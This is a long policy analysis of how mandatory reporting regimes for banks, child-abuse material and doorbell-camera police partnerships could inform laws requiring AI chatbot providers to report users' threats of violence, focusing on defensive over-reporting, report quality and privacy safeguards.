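2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it sees a high or low signal of suspicion, which is correct with probability δ (more than one half).
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, at cost c.
4. The government sees whether there is a report, but not the signal behind it, and decides how hard to investigate.
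5. If the government proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank an amount F. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

After a low signal, the chance that the transaction is laundering falls to

β₀ = α(1 − δ) ÷ (α + δ − 2αδ)

A low-signal transaction still has a small chance, β₀, of being laundering. If I₀ is the chance that the government uncovers laundering nobody reported, F is the fine for not reporting it, and c is the cost of a report, the bank will report a low-signal transaction whenever β₀ × I₀ × F is greater than c. A high enough fine therefore makes the bank report everything, which leaves the government knowing no more than if it had received no reports.

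Suppose a compliance officer thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a customer is a criminal. If the fine for missing a criminal is $1 million and the authorities would always find out, the expected penalty for not reporting the customer is $1,000. If filing a report costs less than that, the bank can expect to save money by reporting this customer and every other customer who is equally likely to be a criminal.

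Estimates of what a SAR costs vary enough to change whether the bank in the example would report everyone. An industry survey cited in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* puts the average SAR at 21.41 hours of work, ten times FinCEN's estimate. At an assumed $50 an hour, the survey's figure comes to about $1,070 and FinCEN's to $107. The bank would barely hold back at $1,070 and would report everyone at $107. Takáts warned that new technology could lower the cost of reporting and lead to more crying wolf, and software that drafts reports would have that effect.

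To see how this affects the police, suppose a bank has 100,000 customers. Its monitoring flags 1,000 who look very suspicious, of whom 200 are criminals. The other 99,000 include 99 criminals, the same 0.1% as before. Monitoring costs $10 per customer, each report costs $100, and the police can investigate 1,000 people.

| Fine for each criminal the bank misses | Cheapest course for the bank | Reports | Criminals police find |
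|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Skip monitoring and pay the fines | 0 | About 3 |
| $50,000 | Report the 1,000 suspicious customers | 1,000 | 200 |
| $1 million | Report everyone | 100,000 | About 3 |

If the fine is $1 million for each unreported criminal, leaving out the 99,000 ordinary-looking customers would save the bank $9.9 million in filing costs but expose it to $99 million in fines, so it reports every customer. The police then have the names of all 299 criminals, but they can't tell which customers the bank actually suspected, so they do no better than if they had picked customers at random.

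In this example, any fine between $5,500 and $100,000 gives the good result. Takáts would also consider a fee for each report. With the fine still at $1 million, a fee of more than $900 would push the cost of a report above $1,000, and the bank would stop filing on people it didn't really suspect. The government could return the fees to the industry, as long as a bank's refund didn't depend on how many reports it filed. He also proposes temporarily exempting banks with a good reporting record from fines.

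His oddest conclusion is that the fine should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government investigates serious crimes harder and is already more likely to catch a bank that missed one. Legislators are unlikely to support this soon after a massacre.

The American evidence fits the model only loosely. FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. SAR filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions fell from their 1999 peak, but the fall began before the Patriot Act of 2001 and FinCEN's first fines. The FBI also moved many agents from ordinary crime to terrorism after the September 11 attacks. Takáts may still be right, because other fines had been rising since 1996, but these trends are not enough to tell.

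A stronger study, however, suggests that pressure can improve reporting as well as inflate it. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential Italian data to compare banks' reporting before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took some action afterwards, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This may be because inspectors look at how a bank works, whereas the fine in Takáts's model punishes each missed case.

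Real SARs contain a written account of the suspicion, and police can search and sort them. The model also leaves out these features, which reduce the harm from dilution. An officer who looks up a known suspect will find the reports on that person however many others are in the database. Dilution does the most harm when police are looking for people they've never heard of, as is usually the case with chatbot referrals.

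Industries new to reporting may be especially prone to doing it poorly. *Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026), by the Egmont Group, an international network of the agencies that receive these reports, finds that defensive or poor-quality reports make it harder for countries with weaker systems to produce useful intelligence. It singles out reports from non-financial businesses, which have less experience with reporting.

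### Closed accounts and political search terms

A SAR doesn't oblige the bank to close the account. But a customer who keeps setting off alerts costs the bank money and may expose it to a fine, so closing the account is often the cheapest solution. Baer told the Senate in *Testimony of Greg Baer* that banks were leaving whole regions and lines of business that regulators considered high-risk. A customer whose account is closed for these reasons can't find out whether a SAR was involved.

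Cannabis businesses are the clearest case. Banks have to file SARs on them because the drug is illegal under federal law, though many states have legalized it. The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025) reports that in about 80% of these filings the bank merely notes that the customer sells cannabis, and in another 13% it notes that it has ended the relationship.

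Chatbot providers can drop a customer even more easily than banks can. Closing an account loses the bank a depositor and may leave the customer unable to receive wages, while banning a subscriber costs a chatbot provider about $20 a month. If the law punished providers for every attacker they missed, they would probably ban many more people who write about violence, as well as report them.

Banks have also faced scrutiny over what they search for. In January 2024 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, revealed that after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, FinCEN had circulated material to banks that suggested searching payment messages for terms such as "TRUMP" and "MAGA". Jordan called this surveillance of Americans' political views. The terms had some use in investigating a riot by Trump's supporters, if banks combined them with other evidence,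 such as travel to Washington that week. On their own, they would also flag people with no connection to the riot, such as someone repaying a friend for a MAGA hat.

The same material included one bank's slides on using card purchases to spot possible "active shooters". The search terms included the names of ordinary sporting-goods shops, which raises the base-rate problem again. It is unclear how many customers, if any, banks reported because of these suggestions.

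The government's priorities will also change after the reports are in the database. In its review of 2025, FinCEN says its work serves "the Administration's highest national security and law enforcement priorities", which then included cartels and Iran. It has also gone back through 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025 to study human smuggling. Most people would accept that use, but the customers and banks involved had no say in it.

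### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks they could stop filing suspicious activity reports just because a transaction came close to $10,000. Banks could also stop running a separate review after filing to see whether the suspicious activity had continued, and stop writing down why they decided not to file.

The first two changes should reduce defensive work. The last also saves time, but it removes the record an inspector would most want to read after a failure. When Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge, they wanted the company to explain its decision not to report.

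FinCEN (2026) then proposed a broader rule in April that would let banks move staff and money towards higher-risk customers and activities. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* quotes FinCEN's admission that "it is not possible for a financial institution to detect and report all" illicit transactions. The most sensible part of the proposal is that regulators would generally save serious action for "significant or systemic failures" once a bank had set up a proper programme. In Takáts's terms, this would lower the expected fine for a single miss while still punishing a bank that doesn't monitor at all.

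The rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues a final version, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. The public had until 9 June 2026 to comment, so the rule would take effect in mid-2027 at the earliest. The consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the proposal would not change the SAR requirements themselves or make police more open about how they use the reports.

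### From payments to conversations

Chatbot providers would have a stronger incentive than banks to report defensively. In the earlier illustration, only about 1 in 10,000 of the million flagged users was planning an attack. If a provider owed $100 million for each attacker it failed to report, its expected liability for not reporting any one flagged user would be almost $10,000. Paying people to review the flags would reduce the number of reports only if the reviewers could clear users with great confidence. Otherwise, it would be cheaper to report all million users to the police.

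Legislators can avoid this by penalizing a provider for lacking a competent review process or ignoring its own, rather than for each wrong prediction. A fee for reporting a possible murderer would be hard to defend, but requiring a named employee to explain each referral in writing would have much the same effect. Each explanation would take an hour or two, and police would receive it along with the chat.

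Feedback is easier to arrange for chatbots than for banks because chatbot companies still make few reports. Police could return a short form on each of OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals a quarter, and within a year or two the company would learn which kinds of conversation had led officers to a real danger. Returning a form on each report would be impractical at 4.8 million reports a year.

Banks can also warn one another. Over 7,200 financial institutions have registered to share information on suspected money laundering and terrorism, and FinCEN counts about 65,000 SARs in 2025 that referred to such sharing. The shared warnings that de Mello Barreto wants for AI developers could work similarly, but they could get an innocent person banned everywhere at once. Each warning would therefore need an expiry date and a way to appeal.

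The 30-day SAR timetable doesn't suit threats of violence. It may be fast enough for a laundering case that takes years to build, but someone has to read a report of a planned shooting the same day. FinCEN already handles urgent fraud separately, through a programme that asks foreign partners to freeze stolen money before it disappears. In fiscal 2025, partners froze about half of the $363 million that victims reported to the programme. Chatbot referrals need a similar urgent channel much more than a database.

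Permanent secrecy is also harder to justify for AI providers than for banks. A bank keeps quiet because the customer might move the money or change his methods, and that risk can last for years. If police visit a user and decide that he's harmless, he already knows about the report. If they decide not to visit, the reason for secrecy fades once the danger has passed. Cheon and colleagues recommend notifying users at that point. Unlike bank customers, they would then have a chance to correct the record.

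The biggest difference is that banks report payments, which have an amount and a counterparty, meaning the person or business on the other side. If a bank reports a series of $9,500 deposits, nobody disputes that they took place, and if the money went to another bank, that bank has a matching record. Police can check much of the suspicion without approaching the customer. Legislators can also adjust the volume of reports by changing the dollar threshold, and can predict the result. FinCEN calculated that doubling the $5,000 threshold would have cut banks' SARs by 21% in 2018, according to GAO.

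A conversation has no dollar amount that could serve as a reporting threshold, and the only other party to it is the chatbot. To find out whether a user meant what he wrote, police have to investigate him and often talk to him. A weak SAR can sit unread with little harm, but police who receive a weak report of a murder plot must either visit someone's home or worry that they should have.

Keeping such reports in case they prove useful later, as FinCEN does, would also leave police with outdated information about users. An account number in an old SAR is still accurate ten years later, but a user's threat to kill his father, typed at 17 after an argument, may by then be no guide to what he is like. An officer who searched his name over a burglary would still find it. A law that requires AI providers to send chats to the police should therefore also set a date for deleting them, unless they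 have become evidence in a case.

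## What child-abuse reporting shows about the receiving end

US law already requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC sends the reports to police forces, which have to decide what to do about each one, as they would with a report of a planned shooting. Bank reports, by contrast, mostly sit in a database until an investigator searches for a name.

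### What the law requires

*Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, requires a provider to report to NCMEC's CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent offence involving abuse material. It does not require the provider to monitor users or search for such material.

The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, meaning attempts to lure a child into sexual activity. It also raised the maximum fine for knowingly and willfully failing to report. For the largest providers, the maximum is now $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for later ones.

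The statute treats future crimes differently, allowing but not requiring a provider to report when the facts indicate that an offence involving abuse material "may be planned or imminent". Because Congress left these predictions to the companies' discretion, the law is a weaker model for a duty to report threats of violence.

Once NCMEC has a report, its staff try to locate the user and the child. They send most reports they can trace within the United States to one of 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which investigate or hand the case to local police. Federal agencies get the reports staff can't trace to a particular area, and foreign police get most of the rest. NCMEC must make every report available to some police agency, even if its staff think it is useless.

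### What AI companies send

OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports from January to June 2026, up from about 75,000 in the first half of 2025, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says the company finds child sexual abuse material with tools including a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. OpenAI files roughly 300 reports to NCMEC for every referral it makes over violence. It doesn't publish how many of its NCMEC reports turn out to be mistaken.

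NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports from all companies and the public in 2025, of which 1.5 million had some connection with generative AI. NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. For half a year, many people took this increase for a surge in AI-made abuse images.

Most of the increase came from Amazon. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains how Amazon's reports were mistaken for reports of AI-generated images. The CyberTipline form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for an AI-made image, a request for one, or an old image found in training data. Amazon's AI division ticked it 380,000 times in the first half of 2025. The New York Times reported a flood of AI-generated images, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. In January 2026 Bloomberg found that none of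 Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had collected images from the web to train its models and was checking them against known abuse images.

Police could do nothing with these reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said that Amazon had provided "very little to almost no information", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not even include the files or their hashes.

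Most of Amazon's reports were also wrong. Amazon later had people check all 1,098,047 of its training-data reports for 2025 and found that 4,376 concerned real abuse material. It retracted the other 1,093,671, about 5% of everything the CyberTipline received that year. Amazon's precision was 0.4%, worse than the 0.9% in the earlier illustration about people planning attacks, even though finding copies of known images is one of the easiest tasks for detection software. Amazon had set its software to accept loose matches so that it wouldn't miss anything. The reports named no suspects, so they probably didn't lead police to visit anyone, but a provider that was equally cautious about missing threats would be reporting its own users.

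Without Amazon, the AI-related total is far smaller. NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports of people who possessed AI-made abuse material, generated it or tried to generate it. In a separate breakdown, it counts just over 7,000 who actually generated or possessed it.

Other AI companies also sent incomplete reports. NCMEC lists 12 companies whose 2025 reports lacked enough information to locate the offence more than half the time. They include xAI, the image-generation company Invoke AI, and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. OpenAI isn't on the list. NCMEC says that Amazon and xAI improved markedly in early 2026.

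### What police do with the reports

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) is the best account of what happens next. It draws on interviews with 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers, and staff at NCMEC and technology companies. The researchers also spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*. Interviews are a good way to learn why a system gets stuck, but they can't measure how often it does. The companies that agreed to talk also look for abuse material, so the study probably makes the industry seem more diligent than it is.

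Officers described far more work than they could do. A single task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, and just finding out which police force should handle a report can take several subpoenas. But Grossman and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of telling which reports are urgent was a bigger problem than the volume. Of two nearly identical reports, each about one person uploading one image, one may lead nowhere and the other to a child who is being abused. One report about a single image led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse.

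Without a better way to choose, many officers start with reports about people whose names they recognize, such as registered sex offenders, or people in positions of trust, such as teachers. The same habit might have led the RCMP to prioritize a referral about Van Rootselaar, whose name they knew well, but it would not help them pick out a report about an attacker with no record.

Several things make it unnecessarily hard for police to choose which reports to pursue. Companies often report widely shared memes that technically count as abuse material without ticking the box that marks them as memes. In 40% of the actionable reports that reached task forces with a file attached, the company did not say that anyone had viewed any of the files. Because of court rulings on private searches, police often get a warrant before opening such files. Companies also overuse the high-priority label. Officers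 put other work aside when they see it, then find that the offender is in West Africa and out of reach. Some suspect that companies use the label to shift the blame if a child comes to harm.

Grossman and colleagues call this a "hot potato" dynamic. The company reports anything doubtful because the law penalizes failure to report, NCMEC forwards the report because the law requires it to, and the police are left to deal with it. One employee at a company new to the system told the interviewers that it was best to over-report, then asked them whether that was right.

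Even so, many interviewees called the system extremely valuable. Estimates of how many American reports lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%, though the higher figure comes from one officer and both cover only reports sent to task forces. Another officer estimated that 3.8% of his state's reports in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to help for one being blackmailed. At that rate, hundreds of thousands of reports would lead to help for many children.

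### How many reports prove relevant

Germany's federal police (BKA) received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, and 106,353 of them were relevant under German criminal law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025). The BKA's president said it forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. That number is probably lower partly because several reports can concern one person.

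Police's inability to trace some users also explains some of this. In 2023 the BKA could link the internet address in a relevant report to a subscriber in only 41% of cases, according to a document from Lower Saxony's state parliament, the Landtag Niedersachsen. The share of leads that end with police identifying a suspect is higher, 75% according to the BKA's president, presumably because police have other clues such as email addresses. The government told the Bundestag (2025) that a considerable share of the cases German police solve already depends on these reports.

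The Irish figures look worse. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) obtained data on the 4,192 reports that Irish police received in 2020. Police confirmed that at least 471 (11%) were not abuse material, and gave examples such as children playing on a beach. EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, says that 20% of the reports were abuse material and fewer than 10% were actionable. Both organisations were campaigning against a European plan to require scanning. The 20% figure also doesn't mean that the other 80% were mistakes, since more than two-thirds of the reports are in neither the 20% nor the 11%.

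| Reports | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon training data, 2025 | Confirmed as abuse material by human review | 0.4% |
| Ireland, 2020 | Constituted abuse material | 20% |
| Belgium, 2021 | Content that broke Belgian law | 40% |
| Germany, 2024 | Relevant under German criminal law | 52% |
| US task forces | Led to an arrest | 5% to 7.6% |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the countries. An image can be illegal in California and legal in Belgium, where the age of consent may differ. A report can also be correct but useless, for example when someone shares an old image in outrage. A law on reporting threats would need to define in advance which measure counts as success. Otherwise a provider could quote the share of reports that met the legal definition while police complained about the share that were useful.

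### The fathers Google reported

In August 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on two fathers, one in San Francisco and one in Houston, who had photographed their small sons' genitals for a doctor. Their phones copied the pictures to Google's servers, where software flagged them. The pictures were new, so they couldn't have been on any list of known abuse images. Google uses a classifier to find new images, and it correctly detected a naked child but couldn't determine why each father had taken the pictures.

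Google closed both accounts, and police investigated both men and cleared them. The San Francisco father found out about the investigation only when police wrote to tell him it was over. The detective had tried to reach him earlier, but Google had supplied his email address and phone number, and both stopped working when it closed his account. Google refused to restore the account even after police cleared him.

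The mistake was about the father's purpose, which makes this the closest case in the child-abuse system to that of a wrongly reported novelist. The police corrected the mistake because a detective read the evidence carefully. But the company had cut off the easiest way for the detective to ask the father for an explanation, and nothing obliged it to accept the detective's conclusion. A provider that reports a user should keep a way for police to contact the user, even if it bans the account, and should review the ban if police clear the user.

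### Lessons for the design of a reporting channel

*Reporting requirements of providers* leaves most of a report's contents to the company's "sole discretion", and companies have to fill in little beyond the type of incident and its date and time. Officers most want to know who the user is, where he was when he uploaded the file, exactly what he sent and when, and who the victim is. A law on reporting threats should make the equivalent fields compulsory from the start.

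The form should also have separate boxes for different facts. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) lists the CyberTipline's labels for sorting reports, including "potentialMeme", "viral" and "generativeAi". The last of these caused months of confusion because it could mean at least four things. A "violent content" box on a threat form would be just as ambiguous, since it would cover a threat, a short story and a question about a past massacre.

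A reviewer's doubts belong in the report too. One officer told Grossman and colleagues that a company kept sending him reports about hacked accounts. It gave him the dates of password changes but never said it suspected hacking, so he felt obliged to investigate the owners. Some companies avoid giving such opinions because a wrong guess could damage a prosecution. Others clearly mark them as opinions for police to verify, and officers find those reports exceptionally helpful. If a reviewer thinks a murder plot is probably fiction but isn't sure, police should know that before they decide whether to force entry.

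Companies rarely hear what became of their reports. NCMEC has a form on which police can record the outcome, but officers seldom have time to fill it in. One company instead counted how often police later sent it legal process about a user it had reported, a rough sign that someone was investigating. Blunt criticism is also useful feedback. Another company had been automatically reporting images that its software had misjudged, and NCMEC's email about this was so polite that staff didn't realize how serious the problem was. They looked into it only after NCMEC warned that it would name the company publicly.

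Police also need time to follow up. Until May 2024, companies had to preserve reported material for only 90 days, and officers often reached a case after the company had deleted the data. Congress then extended the period to a year, about two weeks after the Stanford study came out.

Reports that cross borders cause the most trouble. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States, and NCMEC works with police in 170 countries. The text of the reports is usually in English. Mexico received 717,468 reports in 2023. A small federal team handles them, and judges often refuse to admit them as evidence because no court ordered the disclosure. Foreign police who want more data from an American company generally have to make a formal government-to-government request, which can take 10 months to two years.

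For threats, a delay like that would make the follow-up worthless. A report sent to another country therefore has to include enough of the conversation, competently translated, for police to judge it at once. Cheon and colleagues' rule that a provider should send only what is necessary still applies, but more is necessary when police can't easily request the rest later. The South Korean who threatened Anthropic on 24 November was visited on 2 December, which would have been too late if he had meant it.

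The law should also settle who gets a report when nobody knows where the user is. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a provider that can't identify the member state concerned must inform the authorities where it is established, Europol, or both, according to a Bundestag document.

### Why threats are different

NCMEC shares a list of more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, and its analysts look at each image or video at least three times before adding its hash. The list is useful because offenders keep circulating the same files. Fewer than half of the images companies reported in 2025 were unique, and one child's pictures have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. People who plan attacks don't copy their plans from one another word for word, so a shared list of threatening sentences would miss almost all of them, and it would flag people quoting films.

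A report of a threat also becomes less useful much faster than a report of child abuse material. Cheon and colleagues point out that providers must report such material whether or not any harm is imminent. An officer who opens one of these reports after three months may still find a child to rescue, but by then a threat has usually either come to nothing or ended in an attack.

Online enticement is a better comparison for threats typed to a chatbot than abuse images are, because companies have to judge it from conversations. The CyberTipline received 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025, 158% more than the year before, and NCMEC attributes part of the rise to the new legal duty to report it. More than 800 of the reports involved an offender who travelled to meet a child. A legal duty to report threats would probably cause a similar jump. Enticement is still easier to judge than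 a threat typed to a chatbot, because the user is talking to someone he believes is a child, and what he writes can itself be the crime.

### A clearinghouse for threats

A clearinghouse for threats would still be useful. A small provider doesn't know which police force to call in Manitoba, and a local officer who gets an email from an AI company may not know whether to believe it. A central body could verify the sender, find the right force and notice when two companies report the same person.

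The body that receives threat reports should be able to close one without forwarding it, which NCMEC cannot do. Grossman and colleagues are wary of letting NCMEC do this because it might close a report that could have saved a child. Closing threat reports carries a similar risk, but a police visit to a harmless person does more damage than an unread report about a meme. Trained threat assessors should decide which reports to close, record their reasons, and have an outside reviewer check a sample of the closed reports.

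The staffing is manageable as long as referrals stay rare. Suppose six companies each made 200 referrals a quarter, about as many as OpenAI does. The clearinghouse would get about 13 a day. At four hours each, it would need about a dozen full-time assessors, plus extra staff to cover nights. If heavy fines led providers to refer the million flagged users from the earlier illustration, assessing them would take more than 2,000 people a full year.

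The clearinghouse would also need rules on which foreign police it deals with. Nearly every country bans the sexual abuse of children, but some governments treat an insult to the president as a threat. The clearinghouse should send a report abroad only if the user's words describe serious violence against a person, and it should be able to stop sending reports to a country that misuses them.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that Irish police kept data on every report they received, including those about images that turned out to be innocent. When police clear someone, the clearinghouse should delete its copy of the report and tell the police and the provider to delete theirs, except for a minimal record that auditors can use to count mistakes.

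### A clearinghouse for biological and cyber misuse

A body for biological and cyber misuse would have a different job. De Mello Barreto proposes that it mainly warn other AI companies, and that it collect reports of failed attempts as well as successful attacks.

Cyber misuse is the part of the problem most like abuse images, because attackers reuse malicious code and the servers that control it. Companies could share lists of both and match them automatically, though they would have to allow for security researchers, who handle the same code for legitimate reasons. Amazon's experience suggests that companies would also need to agree on a matching threshold and have a person check a sample of the matches before reporting in bulk.

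Reports about biological threats would contain much less that could be matched against known material, so scientists would have to read them. They would usually have days to do so because a biological weapon takes time to make. Before sending anything to the police, they could check whether the user's laboratory exists and whether the user works there.

The reports could be dangerous, because a conversation that shows how close someone came to making a pathogen may also show the next person how to do it. Congress already requires NCMEC's contractors, who store illegal images, to encrypt the files, let as few employees as possible see them and pass an independent security audit every year. A biological clearinghouse would need at least that much protection, and its warnings to other companies should identify the account and the type of request without repeating what the model told the user.

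## What doorbell-camera partnerships show about police access

Statutes created the channels through which banks and internet companies report their customers. Ring, a doorbell-camera company that Amazon bought in 2018, built its own channel to American police without a statute, and has since redesigned it, closed it and reopened it. AI providers are starting to make similar arrangements, such as OpenAI's direct contact points for Canadian police, and they face many of the same choices.

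### From free doorbells to a request form

A Ring doorbell films whoever comes near it, and owners who pay for storage can watch the recordings for weeks afterward. In 2017 Ring launched Neighbors, a free app on which people post videos and warnings about crime in their area. Police departments that joined could use a special version of the app to ask owners for footage.

The early partnerships also helped Ring sell cameras. *Cute videos, but little evidence* (Farivar, 2020), an NBC News report, found that Ring gave some departments free doorbells to hand out in return for promoting the app and the cameras. The terms also limited what the public could learn. *Ring Neighbors & NPSS* (Friedman, Heydari and colleagues, 2021), an audit by New York University's Policing Project, describes confidentiality clauses and police statements that Ring had written or approved. Ring told at least one department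 not to show the public how police requested videos. Ring had asked for the audit and gave the auditors access to its internal documents. The auditors kept control of the report but agreed to leave out some figures.

The network grew quickly. The audit counts 62 agencies that joined in 2018, 696 in 2019 and 913 in 2020. By late 2023 more than 2,600 police departments belonged, according to Scientific American's *Do Video Doorbells Really Prevent Crime?*

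At first, an officer wrote a request and Ring emailed it to owners in the area who had stored video from the time in question. Nobody else could see the request. In June 2021 Ring replaced the emails with public posts on Neighbors, called Requests for Assistance. Each post had to give a case number and the type of incident, and could cover at most 12 hours and half a square mile. Ring staff checked each post before publishing it. Police never learned who had seen a request, and they got an owner's address only if the owner sent a video.

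These limits do not seem to have hindered the police much. Ring told the auditors that no department had objected and that the number of requests stayed about the same. Owners shared fewer videos and police downloaded fewer, but police downloaded a larger share of what they received, perhaps because owners were sending less unneeded footage.

### Closed in 2024, reopened in 2025

In January 2024, Ring announced in *Ring Announces New Neighbors App Features, Sunsets Request for Assistance Post* (Kuhn, 2024) that it would end the request tool. The company gave no reason, according to PBS's *Ring will no longer allow police to request doorbell camera footage* (2024). Police in Santa Monica, California, expected the change to have some impact on investigations, according to *Ring Discontinues App Police Use to Request Video Footage* (Casuso, 2024).

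The tool was gone for about 19 months. In 2025 Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, came back to run the company and wanted it to return "to its founding identity as a crime-prevention tool", according to a Business Insider report cited in Tom's Guide's *Ring backtracks, lets cops once again request video from your doorbell*. That September, Ring (2025) launched Community Requests with Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras.

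Owners can still refuse, but Axon says any footage they send goes straight into the police case file. Under the old tool, a video disappeared after 30 days unless an officer downloaded it. In 2021, Friedman and colleagues considered a link to an evidence system like Axon's. They thought it could record who had viewed or edited a video, but warned that police might use such systems to store footage for years.

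In October 2025 Ring announced a second partner, Flock Safety, whose cameras read licence plates and alert police when a car matches a "hot list". The partnership would have let officers send Community Requests from Flock's software, according to Engadget's *Ring calls off partnership with police surveillance provider Flock Safety*.

Then Ring ran an advertisement during the February 2026 Super Bowl for Search Party, a feature that uses AI to search a neighbourhood's cameras for lost dogs. Viewers called it "creepy" and "dystopian", according to The Avery Review, an architecture journal. Search Party was not connected to Flock, but people could easily imagine police using a similar tool to look for a person. Some owners also feared that their footage would reach immigration officers through Flock, according to BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott*.

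Ring cancelled the Flock plan on 12 February, saying it would have taken "significantly more time and resources than anticipated" (Ring, 2026). The link had never gone live, and Ring had sent Flock no customer videos. Privacy Guides' *Amazon Cancels Ring Partnership with Flock* (2026) points out that the channel through Axon stayed open.

Ring's position on face recognition has changed too. At the time of the audit, its public policy was not to use the technology in any product or offer it to police, although Amazon had filed patents for a database of "suspicious persons" identified from Ring videos, according to *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024). Senator Markey's office (2026) said that by February 2026 Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who has investigated Ring for years, had written several letters urging the company to stop adding face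 recognition to its doorbells. The promise not to offer it to police may still hold, but anyone who bought a camera because Ring didn't use face recognition was relying on a policy that Ring could change.

### Burglaries, arrests and raccoons

Ring promoted its cameras to cities by saying that burglaries had fallen by 55% in Wilshire Park, a Los Angeles neighbourhood, after it installed about 40 doorbells there in 2015. MIT Technology Review tried to reproduce the figure for *Video doorbell firm Ring says its devices slash crime* (2018) and couldn't. Ring wouldn't share its data or method, and public records showed burglaries rising in the three police districts that contained the doorbells. The Los Angeles police, using a slightly different period, had found a 21% fall, which they adjusted to 42% because burglaries had risen nearby. In 2017 Wilshire Park had more burglaries than in any of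 the previous seven years.

West Valley City in Utah ran a better test from September 2017 to August 2018. It gave doorbells to about a tenth of the households in an area of 764 homes and compared that area with 754 homes next door. Burglaries fell by 41% in the area given doorbells and by 50% in the comparison area. The test provides no evidence that the doorbells reduce burglary. It is also only weak evidence that they don't, because two neighbourhoods are too few and Ring had offered discounts in both, so some of the comparison homes may have had cameras.

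Later reviews also found little evidence that the doorbells reduce crime. In 2023, Scientific American found very little published data. A report from Britain's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats judged the doorbells "unlikely" to have any significant effect on burglary, according to Graham Cluley's *Smart doorbells may be signalling to burglars that you have something*. During the audit, Ring agreed to stop citing crime figures until an independent study had verified them. Siminoff has since said that Ring's cameras, with AI, could almost "zero out crime" within a year, a claim that Pixel Envy's *The Verge Delivers a Bad Article About Amazon’s Ring* disputes.

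Doorbell cameras can help police catch burglars even if they don't deter them. In early 2020 Farivar asked 40 law enforcement agencies in eight states whether Ring footage had led to arrests. Thirteen said it had led to none, thirteen confirmed some, two gave estimates and twelve didn't know. Police in Winter Park, Florida, had made no arrests, although their chief had praised the cameras in a Ring promotional video. They had received clips of raccoons, with requests to deal with the animals. No department collected data on whether its partnership with Ring reduced crime.

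Houston police estimated that more than 100 arrests in over a year were linked to their doorbell-camera partnership. The city has about 16,000 burglaries a year. A police lieutenant there told Farivar, "We have more solvable evidence than we have investigators." The task forces that receive child-abuse reports are also short of investigators.

### What else passed through the channel

Emails that EFF obtained show Los Angeles police using the request tool to ask Ring owners for footage connected with the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. The Intercept (2021) found that the readable part of one request mentioned an unspecified "incident" but no crime, and that the department had blacked out the details of several others. A police spokesman told the BBC that it was "not uncommon" to ask residents to share footage (*Los Angeles police 'wanted Amazon Ring BLM protest footage'*).

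Friedman and colleagues read every request that police sent through Ring in June 2020 and reached a milder conclusion. They found no evidence that departments had asked for footage of the protests themselves, and only rare requests about crimes committed during them. But they thought one LAPD request was too broad because it asked for videos of unspecified injuries, looting and damage. The two accounts differ mainly in how they interpret vague requests. An officer who asks for footage of "damage" near a march may be looking for whoever broke a window, but he'll also receive footage of people who were only walking past.

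Police also made vague requests unrelated to protests. In about 15% of the several thousand requests the auditors reviewed, police didn't name the crime they were investigating, and in a few they asked only for anything suspicious. Ring began rejecting such requests during the audit.

Ring also sent police material they hadn't specifically requested. Officers could sign up for an email whenever someone nearby posted about a crime on Neighbors. *How We Investigated Ring's Crime Alert System for Police Departments*, a 2023 analysis by The Markup, examined 191,554 of these emails that the LAPD received between July 2020 and September 2022. They contained 13,053 different alerts, so each alert went to an average of about 15 inboxes. Ring said it forwarded only posts about crime, but over 30% of a random sample of 1,000 alerts described no crime. Users chose the category for their own posts, and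 some chose "crime" for a stranger who looked out of place.

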